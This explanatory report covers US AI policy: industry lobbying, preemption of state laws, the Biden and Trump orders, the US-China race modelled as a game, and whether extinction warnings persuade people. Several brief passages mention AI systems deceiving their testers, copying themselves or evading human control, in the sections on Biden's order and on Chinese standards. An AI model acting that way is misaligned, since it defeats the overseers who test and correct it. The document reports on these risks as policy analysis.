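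Politico reported that key lawmakers had softened their language. In 2023 Ted Lieu said he was "freaked out" by the most advanced AI. A year later, by then co-chair of a House task force on AI, he said that being scared wasn't enough to write a law, and that he would first want someone to identify the specific danger it would prevent. The task force's chairman, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, had spent months talking to IBM and its allies. He called licensing "the wrong path" and said that his colleagues had become more realistic about AI, and that its dangers did not include "an army of evil robots rising up to take over the world".

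The timing suggests that lobbying may have changed their minds, but there are other possible explanations. Lieu had already told Politico late in 2023 that he wasn't sure AI threatened extinction. Even without prompting from IBM, a careful legislator might want a specific harm identified before passing a law. Nothing terrible had happened in the year since the warnings of 2023, which could also have made legislators less worried.

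If the campaign changed minds, the effect faded. In 2026 Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Obernolte co-wrote a bill on frontier models with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. But neither bill would bring back the licensing plan that Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed in 2023, and the companies in the 2024 campaign had more reason to fear licensing than anything else.

### The fight over state laws

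Companies' attempt to get Congress to preempt state AI laws provides the clearest record of what they asked for and whether they got it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Companies say obeying so many different rules is expensive and slows them down against Chinese rivals.

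CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. Those assumptions look generous, because if Daron Acemoglu's forecast of a 0.66% productivity gain over ten years is right, AI across the whole economy would raise federal tax revenue by perhaps $200 billion over the decade, with or without preemption.

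In 2025 supporters of preemption added a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI to President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate's milder version only barred states from a new $500 million AI infrastructure fund if they regulated AI, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The moratorium was the top priority for big technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and two of Trump's technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, also backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

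Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the moratorium on enforcing state AI laws would undermine state protections for children's safety and privacy. She and Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate, agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws. The deal fell apart during an all-night session, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Blackburn then joined two Democrats and another Republican in proposing to remove the moratorium, and on 1 July the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1.

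The margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it, so even Cruz must have voted against it once it was going to lose. The vote was not a sign of concern about extinction, either. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reported Blackburn's argument that states were the ones protecting children, as well as entertainers whose voices and faces AI can copy. State laws on frontier models survived because the moratorium would also have blocked laws that voters and musicians cared about.

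Republican leaders tried again that November to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). When Congress still did not act, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. It told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, pointed out that an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself.

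In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a four-page AI policy framework. According to eWeek's *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy*, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" to replace "fifty discordant ones". It also supported child safety and worker training, and warned against open-ended liability for companies. Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026) stress in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the framework is not binding. The trade group CCIA welcomed it the same day, and the privacy group EPIC called it "light on protection".

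The companies and the administration have done better against individual states. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a weaker one based mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the new version drops important safety and testing requirements. Also that May, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto another broad AI bill, but he signed it.

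Preemption has also affected federal safety bills. Companies that want to be free of state laws may accept some federal rules in exchange, and Obernolte and Trahan built their bill around that trade. A June draft would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In November, after Democrats won the House, Trahan released a new outline that would let stronger state laws stand, which makes the bill less attractive to the companies. The House and Senate were similarly deadlocked for much of the 1980s over whether federal oil spill legislation should override state laws.

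### The companies disagree

Anthropic opposed the moratorium. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against it in the *New York Times* in June 2025 and asked for a federal transparency standard. That September the company endorsed a California bill, now law, that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

Munis reported in April 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had backed opposing bills in Illinois. OpenAI supported one that would exempt developers of frontier models from liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic supported one that would require public safety plans and reports of catastrophic risks. The companies' allies also fund rival super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

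Wei and colleagues found that many companies that favour AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Trade associations mostly lobby against regulating general-purpose AI, and they can make one faction's position look like an industry consensus.

### Do companies promote fear to shut out rivals?

Some critics think AI companies exaggerate the danger because they want rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established businesses often seek regulation because it keeps newcomers out. When Sam Altman asked Congress to require licences in 2023, many people thought he was doing this. Anthropic faced the same accusation in September 2026, when *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reported that some lawmakers saw the company's call for guardrails as a disguised power grab.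 "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors," said James Lewis, a former diplomat.

Since 2023, most of the largest AI companies have lobbied to remove or prevent rules, which suggests that winning rules to keep out competitors isn't their main strategy. Only three of Wei's 17 interviews touched on using AI policy to affect competition. One of those experts said companies weren't yet doing this, and another thought regulation would add little to the barrier to entry, since training a leading model could already cost a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator partly for fear of regulatory capture, but says technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for protection against competitors in recent decades.

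The theory also doesn't explain the warnings well. I. J. Good and Nick Bostrom wrote about superintelligence before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. The bills aren't well designed for shutting out small rivals, either. Obernolte and Trahan's bill covers only developers who use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, which exempts almost every start-up, though it could still hinder a newcomer trying to catch up with the leaders.

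A narrower version of this claim is more plausible. The former staffer in Wei's study suggested that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. Anthropic was publishing safety plans before any law required them, so a transparency law costs it little. But a company that sincerely believed in the danger would also adopt precautions first and then ask for laws requiring everyone to follow them, so Anthropic's support for such a law doesn't show which motive it has. Support for a rule that would cost Anthropic more than its rivals would be better evidence of sincerity.

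Accusing others of regulatory capture can also be a lobbying tactic. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a LessWrong post, describes companies that allege capture to defeat rules they dislike. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some such accusations, including those from Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups and opposes most regulation of them. A company's motives are poor evidence about the danger, because a company could exaggerate a real risk to gain an advantage or sincerely believe in one that doesn't exist.

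### Would Congress have acted without the lobbyists?

Tanglis and O'Grady's figures can't establish their claim that the surge of mostly corporate lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Companies hire lobbyists when they expect Congress or the president to do something that affects them, so proposals for regulation may have caused the lobbying. POGO linked the jump in spending in the third quarter of 2026 to the prospect of stricter rules. The totals also combine spending for opposing goals, such as Anthropic's lobbying for safety standards and another company's lobbying against them. A good deal of the rest goes to lobbying on copyright, electricity or government contracts.

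Lobbying can't explain why Congress neglected the risk before 2023, either. The number of AI lobbyists stayed at about 1,300 a year from 2020 to 2022, and Congress passed no safety rules for frontier models in those years. Nor does money always win, since the moratorium got only one vote even though some of the richest companies in the world made it their top priority.

But the moratorium required Congress to pass a bill, and blocking one is much easier. A company that wants no law may need to persuade only one committee chairman not to schedule a vote. That conversation could matter more than $130 million in fees, and it may never be disclosed if a chief executive has it over dinner.

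## How have the White House and competition with China shaped the response?

Companies that oppose any AI law can lobby the White House as well as Congress. In 2023, Joe Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to tell the government about their most dangerous AI models. Donald Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office and has mostly treated AI as a race with China. His officials kept testing whether AI models could help with weapons and cyberattacks, but gave less attention to the risk of humans losing control of AI.

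### What Biden ordered

Biden signed his executive order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. It opens with a list of harms that includes fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and threats to national security. It covers catastrophic risk in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. The definition includes three examples of how a model might do this: helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception.

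He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Companies developing such models had to tell the government what they were training, who held the finished model and how they protected it from theft. They also had to report the model's results in "red-team" tests, in which people try to make a system misbehave. Until officials wrote guidance on testing, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on certain dangers, including biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself.

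The reporting rules initially applied to models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological, such as DNA sequences. Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could do 10^20 calculations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would take about twelve days to do 10^26 calculations.

These rules gave the government information but no power to stop a release, so a company could report that its model had deceived its testers and still release it the next day.

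### From "AI safety" to "AI opportunity"

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, in paragraph (ggg) of an order that cancelled many of Biden's other policies too (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). Three days later he told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan for AI (Federal Register, 2025).

Vice President JD Vance explained the new approach at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He promised to keep American AI the world's "gold standard" and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also wanted AI to be free of ideological bias and to create jobs. His best-known line was that the future of AI "is not going to be won by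 hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025).

Vance argued, as many critics of licensing do, that restricting AI would unfairly help the companies already in the lead. He also said that not "all concerns about safety go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). But his examples of bad regulation were European rules on privacy and online misinformation, which have little to do with whether people can control a superintelligence.

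The United States did not sign the summit's joint statement, though more than 60 other nations did, according to the Associated Press (2025). The statement included a pledge to promote access to AI, so the refusal is weak evidence of what American officials thought about extinction. Still, at the first summit, in Britain in 2023, the United States had joined China and 27 other countries in signing a declaration that warned of "unintended issues of control", Wasil and Durgin note.

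In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The old institute's job was to define the risks of AI and advise on how to reduce them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). Lutnick complained in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". The renamed centre would test models under voluntary agreements with their developers and help resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

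Lutnick's department told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" makes a big difference to existential risk, because nobody can demonstrate that a superintelligence would escape until somebody has built one, whereas a tester can show that a model gives good advice on growing a pathogen. The statement doesn't forbid testers from looking for early signs, such as deception or self-copying. The centre's duties even include checking for covert, malicious behaviour, though only in the systems of America's adversaries.

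Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, saw a shift from reducing long-term risks to competing as fast as possible. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, MacKenzie argued that the center had kept its core mission under a new name. MacKenzie was right that the testing would continue, but without Biden's order, companies no longer had a federal duty to report their own results.

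### The AI Action Plan

Trump's advisers published the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race". They compare AI to the space race and call it "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". They promise to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks", but most of the plan is about removing rules, building data centres and selling American AI abroad.

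Catastrophic risk appears near the end. The advisers accept that the most powerful models may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They reason that, because American models are the most advanced, the dangers found in them show what foreign adversaries will soon have. They therefore want the renamed centre to test frontier models in partnership with developers. They also want to require every institution that receives federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers, and to enforce this rather than rely on voluntary compliance. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) put the section on testing first among the proposals he welcomed.

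The plan also has a section on controlling AI, reproduced in CNAS's annotated copy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The advisers admit that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and propose a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, to make AI easier to understand and control. Their stated reason is that the armed forces can't rely on systems whose behaviour they can't predict. The research could also reduce existential risk.

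Janet Egan of CNAS approved of the plan's preparations for AI accidents. She argued that a large accident could turn the public against AI, as a few accidents did with nuclear power, and that America could then lose its lead. An official who cares only about winning the race can accept that argument.

Trump's later order of December 2025 and his legislative framework of March 2026 concentrated on replacing state AI laws with a lighter national standard.

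### Trump, Johnson and the Pentagon in September 2026

In September 2026, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Trump largely dismissed such concerns and said the United States must not fall behind China, according to WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026). On 14 September he called himself "the Hoax Buster" on social media and said the hoax was that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World". He also compared these fears to warnings about climate change (RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster'*, 2026) and asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation (Stan, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, 2026).

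Trump wrote in a post that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. The government does have some power over them, and Biden had used part of it, but officials can use it to prevent a disaster only if they know what a company is building. Fifteen days after the post, Trump signed voluntary safety commitments with AI companies.

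Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, thought the fears of extinction were overstated. He said that companies should slow down if they want to, and that "they don't need the government to tell them". But he said Congress could not impose a moratorium on developing AI, "because then we will lose our edge to China".

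Johnson's two points are in tension. If a country that slows down alone will lose its lead, so will a company, which is why some companies have asked for rules that would also bind their rivals. The point about China also doesn't apply equally to every proposal, since America might lose its lead under a moratorium but probably wouldn't lose it over a few weeks of testing.

At the Pentagon, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, dismissed the warnings as little more than well-written tweets expressing fear of data centres and of change. He thought competition, cooperation within the industry and open communication with the government would be enough to handle the risks, according to the Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026), which relays his remarks from Bloomberg. The warnings came largely from people at Anthropic, a company in a dispute with the Pentagon. The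 same article reports that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, that Anthropic had sued, and that Michael said about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had already moved to other suppliers.

Several Republicans disagreed with the president or the Speaker:

- **Thom Tillis** of North Carolina, who was retiring from the Senate, objected to the word "hoax". But he wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, in a kind of Manhattan Project, after which Congress could write some of them into law.
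- **Josh Hawley** of Missouri demanded details of the Hugging Face break-in from OpenAI. He and Richard Blumenthal had a bill to make the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally, and he wanted to be sure it would continue.
- **Anna Paulina Luna** of Florida asked Johnson to call a special session of the House on AI.
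- **Nathaniel Moran** of Texas was a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down.

### The China argument as a game

Johnson's point about China has the form of a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. The table gives invented scores for the United States, and China's are the same with the roles swapped.

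| | No shared danger | Each racer adds danger | One racer is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the US races | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Only China races | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Both race | 2 | −2 | −2 |

If there is no shared danger, the United States does better by racing, whatever China does. It scores 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if China races. The same is true for China, so both race and score 2, though both would have scored 3 by holding back. A treaty could help them, but each would gain by cheating on it.

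Now suppose each country that races adds a 2% chance that people lose control of a superintelligence, and that both countries would lose 100 points if that happened. Each country that races then lowers both countries' expected scores by 2 points. The United States now does better by holding back, scoring 3 instead of 2 if China holds back and −1 instead of −2 if China races, so it wouldn't need a treaty. With these numbers, holding back is better if racing adds more than a 1% chance of losing control. But someone who thinks Chinese domination would be a disaster might say that racing is worth 20 points instead of one, and the added risk would then have to be above 20%.

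The last column may be closer to what many people in Washington believe. In it, one country racing is enough to create a 4% chance of catastrophe, and a second adds no further risk. If China holds back, the United States should too, because 3 beats 0. If China races, the United States should race as well, because holding back would give up the lead without preventing the danger. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

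So even a large risk of losing control justifies one country holding back alone only if its restraint makes a catastrophe less likely while the other carries on. Otherwise, the case for restraint depends on whether each side can check what the other is doing. Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official who told the House China committee about the two races, suggested that the US hold narrow talks with China on reducing certain risks and on verification, while competing in everything else. The Action Plan recommends exploring chips that can report their location, to catch smugglers. Inspectors might one day use the same feature to check whether either side is breaking an agreement.

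The table also assumes that holding back means falling behind, which may not be true of ordinary precautions. When Dusty Johnson asked the committee's witnesses whether safety would slow America down, Jack Clark of Anthropic compared AI to cars, which sell better with airbags. Another witness, Thomas Mahnken, thought that too much emphasis on safety could slow it down. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, an account of the hearing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Clark about today's models but expects much harder trade-offs later. He also points out that if China mostly copies American advances, faster American progress speeds up China too.

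### Is China racing to AGI?

China's government announced in 2017 a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI, but no date for AGI. However, DeepSeek's founder has described AGI as the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that Alibaba was working towards superintelligence. This suggests that some companies are racing to AGI while the state cares more about adoption, though a secret military programme would be hard to see from outside. The Action Plan called for American intelligence agencies to collect more information about foreign frontier projects.

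When American politicians talk about a race with China, they often mean a competition for customers, which could be won without superintelligence. At the China committee's hearing, Representative Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, warned that the Beijing company Zhipu wanted to establish Chinese systems and standards in emerging markets before the West could establish its own.

Mahnken was wrong when he told the committee that China was having no similar conversation about safety. Wasil and Durgin have collected Chinese statements on the subject, most from 2023 and 2024. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default. Ya-Qin Zhang, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua University, suggested that humanity might have been better off never discovering uranium, and said that every technology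 is like nuclear technology. Zhang and other senior Chinese scientists also joined Western colleagues in calling for "red lines" that would require the immediate shutdown of any AI system that crossed them.

China's main committee for cybersecurity standards has also told providers of generative AI to be cautious about models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. The Chinese government's idea of safe AI includes political obedience, so the same standards tell providers to suspend users who repeatedly enter "illegal" or "unhealthy" requests, and warn against content that violates "core Socialist values".

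These statements undermine the claim that China would never discuss extreme risks from AI, which matters most if the competition is a stag hunt. But they don't show that China would hold back. Wasil and Durgin searched for people who acknowledged extreme risks, so their findings don't show how common such views are. A government can also warn about a danger in the hope that its rivals will slow down.

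### How far do the parties divide?

Biden and Trump plainly differed, but the parties in Congress are less clearly divided. In the LessWrong survey, most of the members worried about safety were Democrats, and most of those who thought mainly about losing to China were Republicans. But of the four members who raised loss of control at the China committee's hearing, two were Democrats and two were Republicans. The main bills on frontier models also have sponsors from both parties. In September 2026, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders both appeared at the "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington.

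The parties disagree more about what the government should do. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants strong federal standards and independent testing, while many Republicans, including Tillis, want industry to lead. A Republican who calls for binding rules also has to contradict a president of their own party.

Biden's order may have helped make the subject partisan by putting reports on dangerous models in the same document as civil rights, labour unions and disinformation. Trump's officials objected strongly to policies of that kind. They proposed in the Action Plan to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guide to AI risk, and Vance and Lutnick both associated safety rules with censorship. A narrower order on weapons and loss of control would have given them less to dislike, though they might still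 have seen it as regulation.

Some Republicans also distrust the people who fund AI safety. Dustin Moskovitz, whose money built Open Philanthropy, has been one of the Democratic Party's largest donors. At the China committee's hearing, Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked Clark how Anthropic handled conflicts of interest, given that members of its team had held influential roles at Open Philanthropy and in the Biden administration. Clark replied that the company's goal was to win the race and make technology that people could rely on. Mowshowitz complained that Hinson was treating a wish not to die as a conflict of interest, while lobbying by big technology companies drew no such suspicion. Ted Cruz's complaint about RAND in 2024 and the Pentagon's slogan against effective altruism in 2026 point to the same distrust.

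It is hard to tell whether this distrust has changed any votes. The Republican senators Mike Rounds and Todd Young had fellows from a programme funded by Open Philanthropy, and Hawley and Moran have proposed some of the stricter bills. Johnson and Tillis cited China and self-regulation when they explained their positions in September 2026, and Roll Call quoted neither on donors. Republicans have also opposed new regulation of many industries whose critics had nothing to do with Moskovitz, so his money probably gave them another reason for a view they already held.

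## Does warning of extinction persuade lawmakers and the public?

The claim that AI could kill everyone may put people off, so some campaigners for AI safety talk to voters about jobs and children, or to officials about cyberattacks, and say little about extinction. Others reply that lawmakers won't act on a danger nobody has explained to them. The evidence so far suggests that the warning can persuade people who have time to hear the argument but does badly as a short message to the public.

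### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, which campaigns for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, has chosen to warn politicians directly about extinction. Its largest campaign is in Britain, where its staff began writing to politicians of all parties in late 2024 without knowing anyone in Parliament. They offered each politician a briefing on extinction risk, then asked them to support a short statement. The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. It also says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should keep its promise to regulate the most powerful systems.

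MPs and staff who saw the statement early on all said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez, who gave the briefings for ControlAI, reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026.

In an earlier post, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), García Martínez describes how she raises extinction risk with lawmakers. She shows them the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and waits while they read the signers' names, because if she simply announced that AI might cause extinction, she would have to prove it to a stranger. Some lawmakers remark that even Bill Gates signed. She then explains why the signers are worried, starting with the fact that developers train AI systems instead of writing them line by line, and don't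 fully understand the result. She also brings polls and newspaper articles. After one parliamentarian interrupted to ask what to do about the problem, García Martínez started suggesting next steps earlier in the meeting.

She estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for simple tasks. One staff member said it was "only good for chicken recipes". A parliamentarian assumed that if a company was building something too dangerous, its board would step in. Some apparent doubt about extinction may therefore be unfamiliarity with the technology.

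At first, about one in three of the lawmakers she briefed signed, and ControlAI later put the figure at about one in two. The first ten signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50 signatures, supporters began introducing their colleagues.

ControlAI is reporting on its own work here. The statement describes what other people have said about extinction, and lawmakers can sign it without agreeing with them. It also asks the government only to do what it had already promised. Politicians who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the argument than those who ignore the invitation.

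The closest thing to an outside evaluation is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, co-written by lgonza of Torchbearer Community. It isn't fully independent, because Torchbearer collaborates with ControlAI, as the post discloses. The post compares ControlAI's campaign, in which it counts 125 signers won by about three full-time staff in 16 months, with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to win over 246 MPs and members of the House of Lords, or roughly 45 a year. ControlAI's rate was 94 a year, or 70 without the signers from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

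ControlAI recruited MPs more slowly than the People's Pledge, which demanded a referendum on the UK's membership of the European Union. The People's Pledge signed up 87 MPs in a year, while ControlAI had fewer than 50 after 16 months, since about half of its signers in the UK Parliament sit in the Lords. ControlAI's campaign was still fast for a small group with an unfamiliar cause. Most of the public already wanted a referendum when the People's Pledge began, but hardly anyone was talking about superintelligence when ControlAI began its campaign.

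The campaign has not yet produced a law. It led to two debates in the House of Lords, and in March 2026 MPs from several parties proposed an amendment that would let a minister shut down AI systems or data centres in an emergency.

In the United States, ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. Most were staff. By May 2026, according to lgonza, ControlAI had met 18 members (about 3% of Congress) and staff from more than 90 offices (about a sixth), with little more than one full-time employee. These figures don't measure how many members were persuaded. ControlAI also says it has helped people send more than 195,000 messages asking elected officials to support a ban. In Britain, more than 10,000 such emails brought in an estimated five to ten signers, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

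On 4 September 2026, after more than a year of ControlAI's briefings, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported that most politicians were focused on other issues. That same week, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Such a ban is ControlAI's main demand, and the briefings may have helped, but Sanders had been warning about superintelligence since February.

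### The risk to a speaker's credibility

Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action later that month, after the former Anthropic researcher's warning. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a senior Democrat on a congressional committee who disagreed with him. "I think he's wrong," the member said, adding that people who arrive with extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The member agreed that Congress needed to understand AI better and supported a special committee on it, partly because it would be "a waste" to have their own staff learn so much about the subject.

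This is only one anonymous opinion, but ControlAI's figures can't show how common it is. García Martínez says parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that an idea is stupid, so she counts signatures and ignores compliments. About half of those briefed didn't sign. Some may have left less willing to listen to anyone who talks about AI risk, but nobody has measured this.

The member's objection applies more strongly to some warnings than to others. Listeners can compare a warning that everyone may die by 2030 with their own experience of AI, and it will look foolish in 2031 if nothing has happened. ControlAI's British statement gives no date or probability, so a politician can sign it without risking their reputation on a forecast.

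### Testing short messages on the public

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 one-sentence messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

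Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons scored in the middle. Those about existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last with most groups, though they came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method forces people to choose, so some theme had to come last. It can't show whether the last-placed messages would still persuade some people, or whether the winning ones would persuade many. It also relies on people's guesses about their own behaviour. In the researchers' focus groups, people worried a lot about their jobs but seldom looked to politics for a solution, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

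*How to mobilize people on AI risk*, by Social Change Lab, a group that studies social movements, reports a similar result from a trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026. The trial measured how willing people were to act after reading about different harms. Environmental damage scored 100 on the group's index, job losses 58 and extinction 14. The two studies differ on how well jobs work as a theme, but extinction came last in both.

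Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations:

- People avoid thinking about their own deaths, and become defensive when someone reminds them.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves very quickly seems unrealistic to them.
- People pay more attention to things they can connect with their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

The researchers took these ideas from work on other subjects and admit that they haven't tested them on AI. The first looks the weakest, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about extinction. In 2022 a large group of laboratories also reported that they could not reproduce one of the underlying theory's classic experiments.

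The third explanation fits the evidence better. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion even though nuclear war, like AI, might have ended civilisation. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. If this explanation is right, a frightening incident would do more to make people care about losing control of AI than any rewording of the warnings.

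### An evening at Harvard

Longer explanations seem to work better, at least on people who choose to hear them. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's views at the start and at the end.

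Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 who answered both times, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The share who strongly agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement rose from 73% to 85%.

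People who knew less about the subject moved further. (The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.)

| How much they already knew | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

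The result for experts depends on two people who changed their minds, so it could easily be due to chance. The result for newcomers is firmer, but it comes from an unusual audience. About 180 people chose to spend an evening on a book with that title, and half of them didn't complete both surveys. Even before the talk, their median estimate was about 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Soares studied the effect of his own talk, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. There was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

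The study fits ControlAI's experience, because most lawmakers are also new to the subject and a briefing gives them time to ask questions. But changing people's minds doesn't by itself make them better informed. If the median AI researcher is right about the danger, Soares made his audience's views less accurate.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics object to warnings of extinction because they think the warnings are too persuasive and draw attention away from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* wanted people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A House of Lords committee later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated, though it did not rule out a catastrophe, and said these fears must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks, images of child abuse and disinformation.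 *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports the committee's view and adds that people in rich countries who worry about extinction tend to overlook suffering that already exists in poorer ones.

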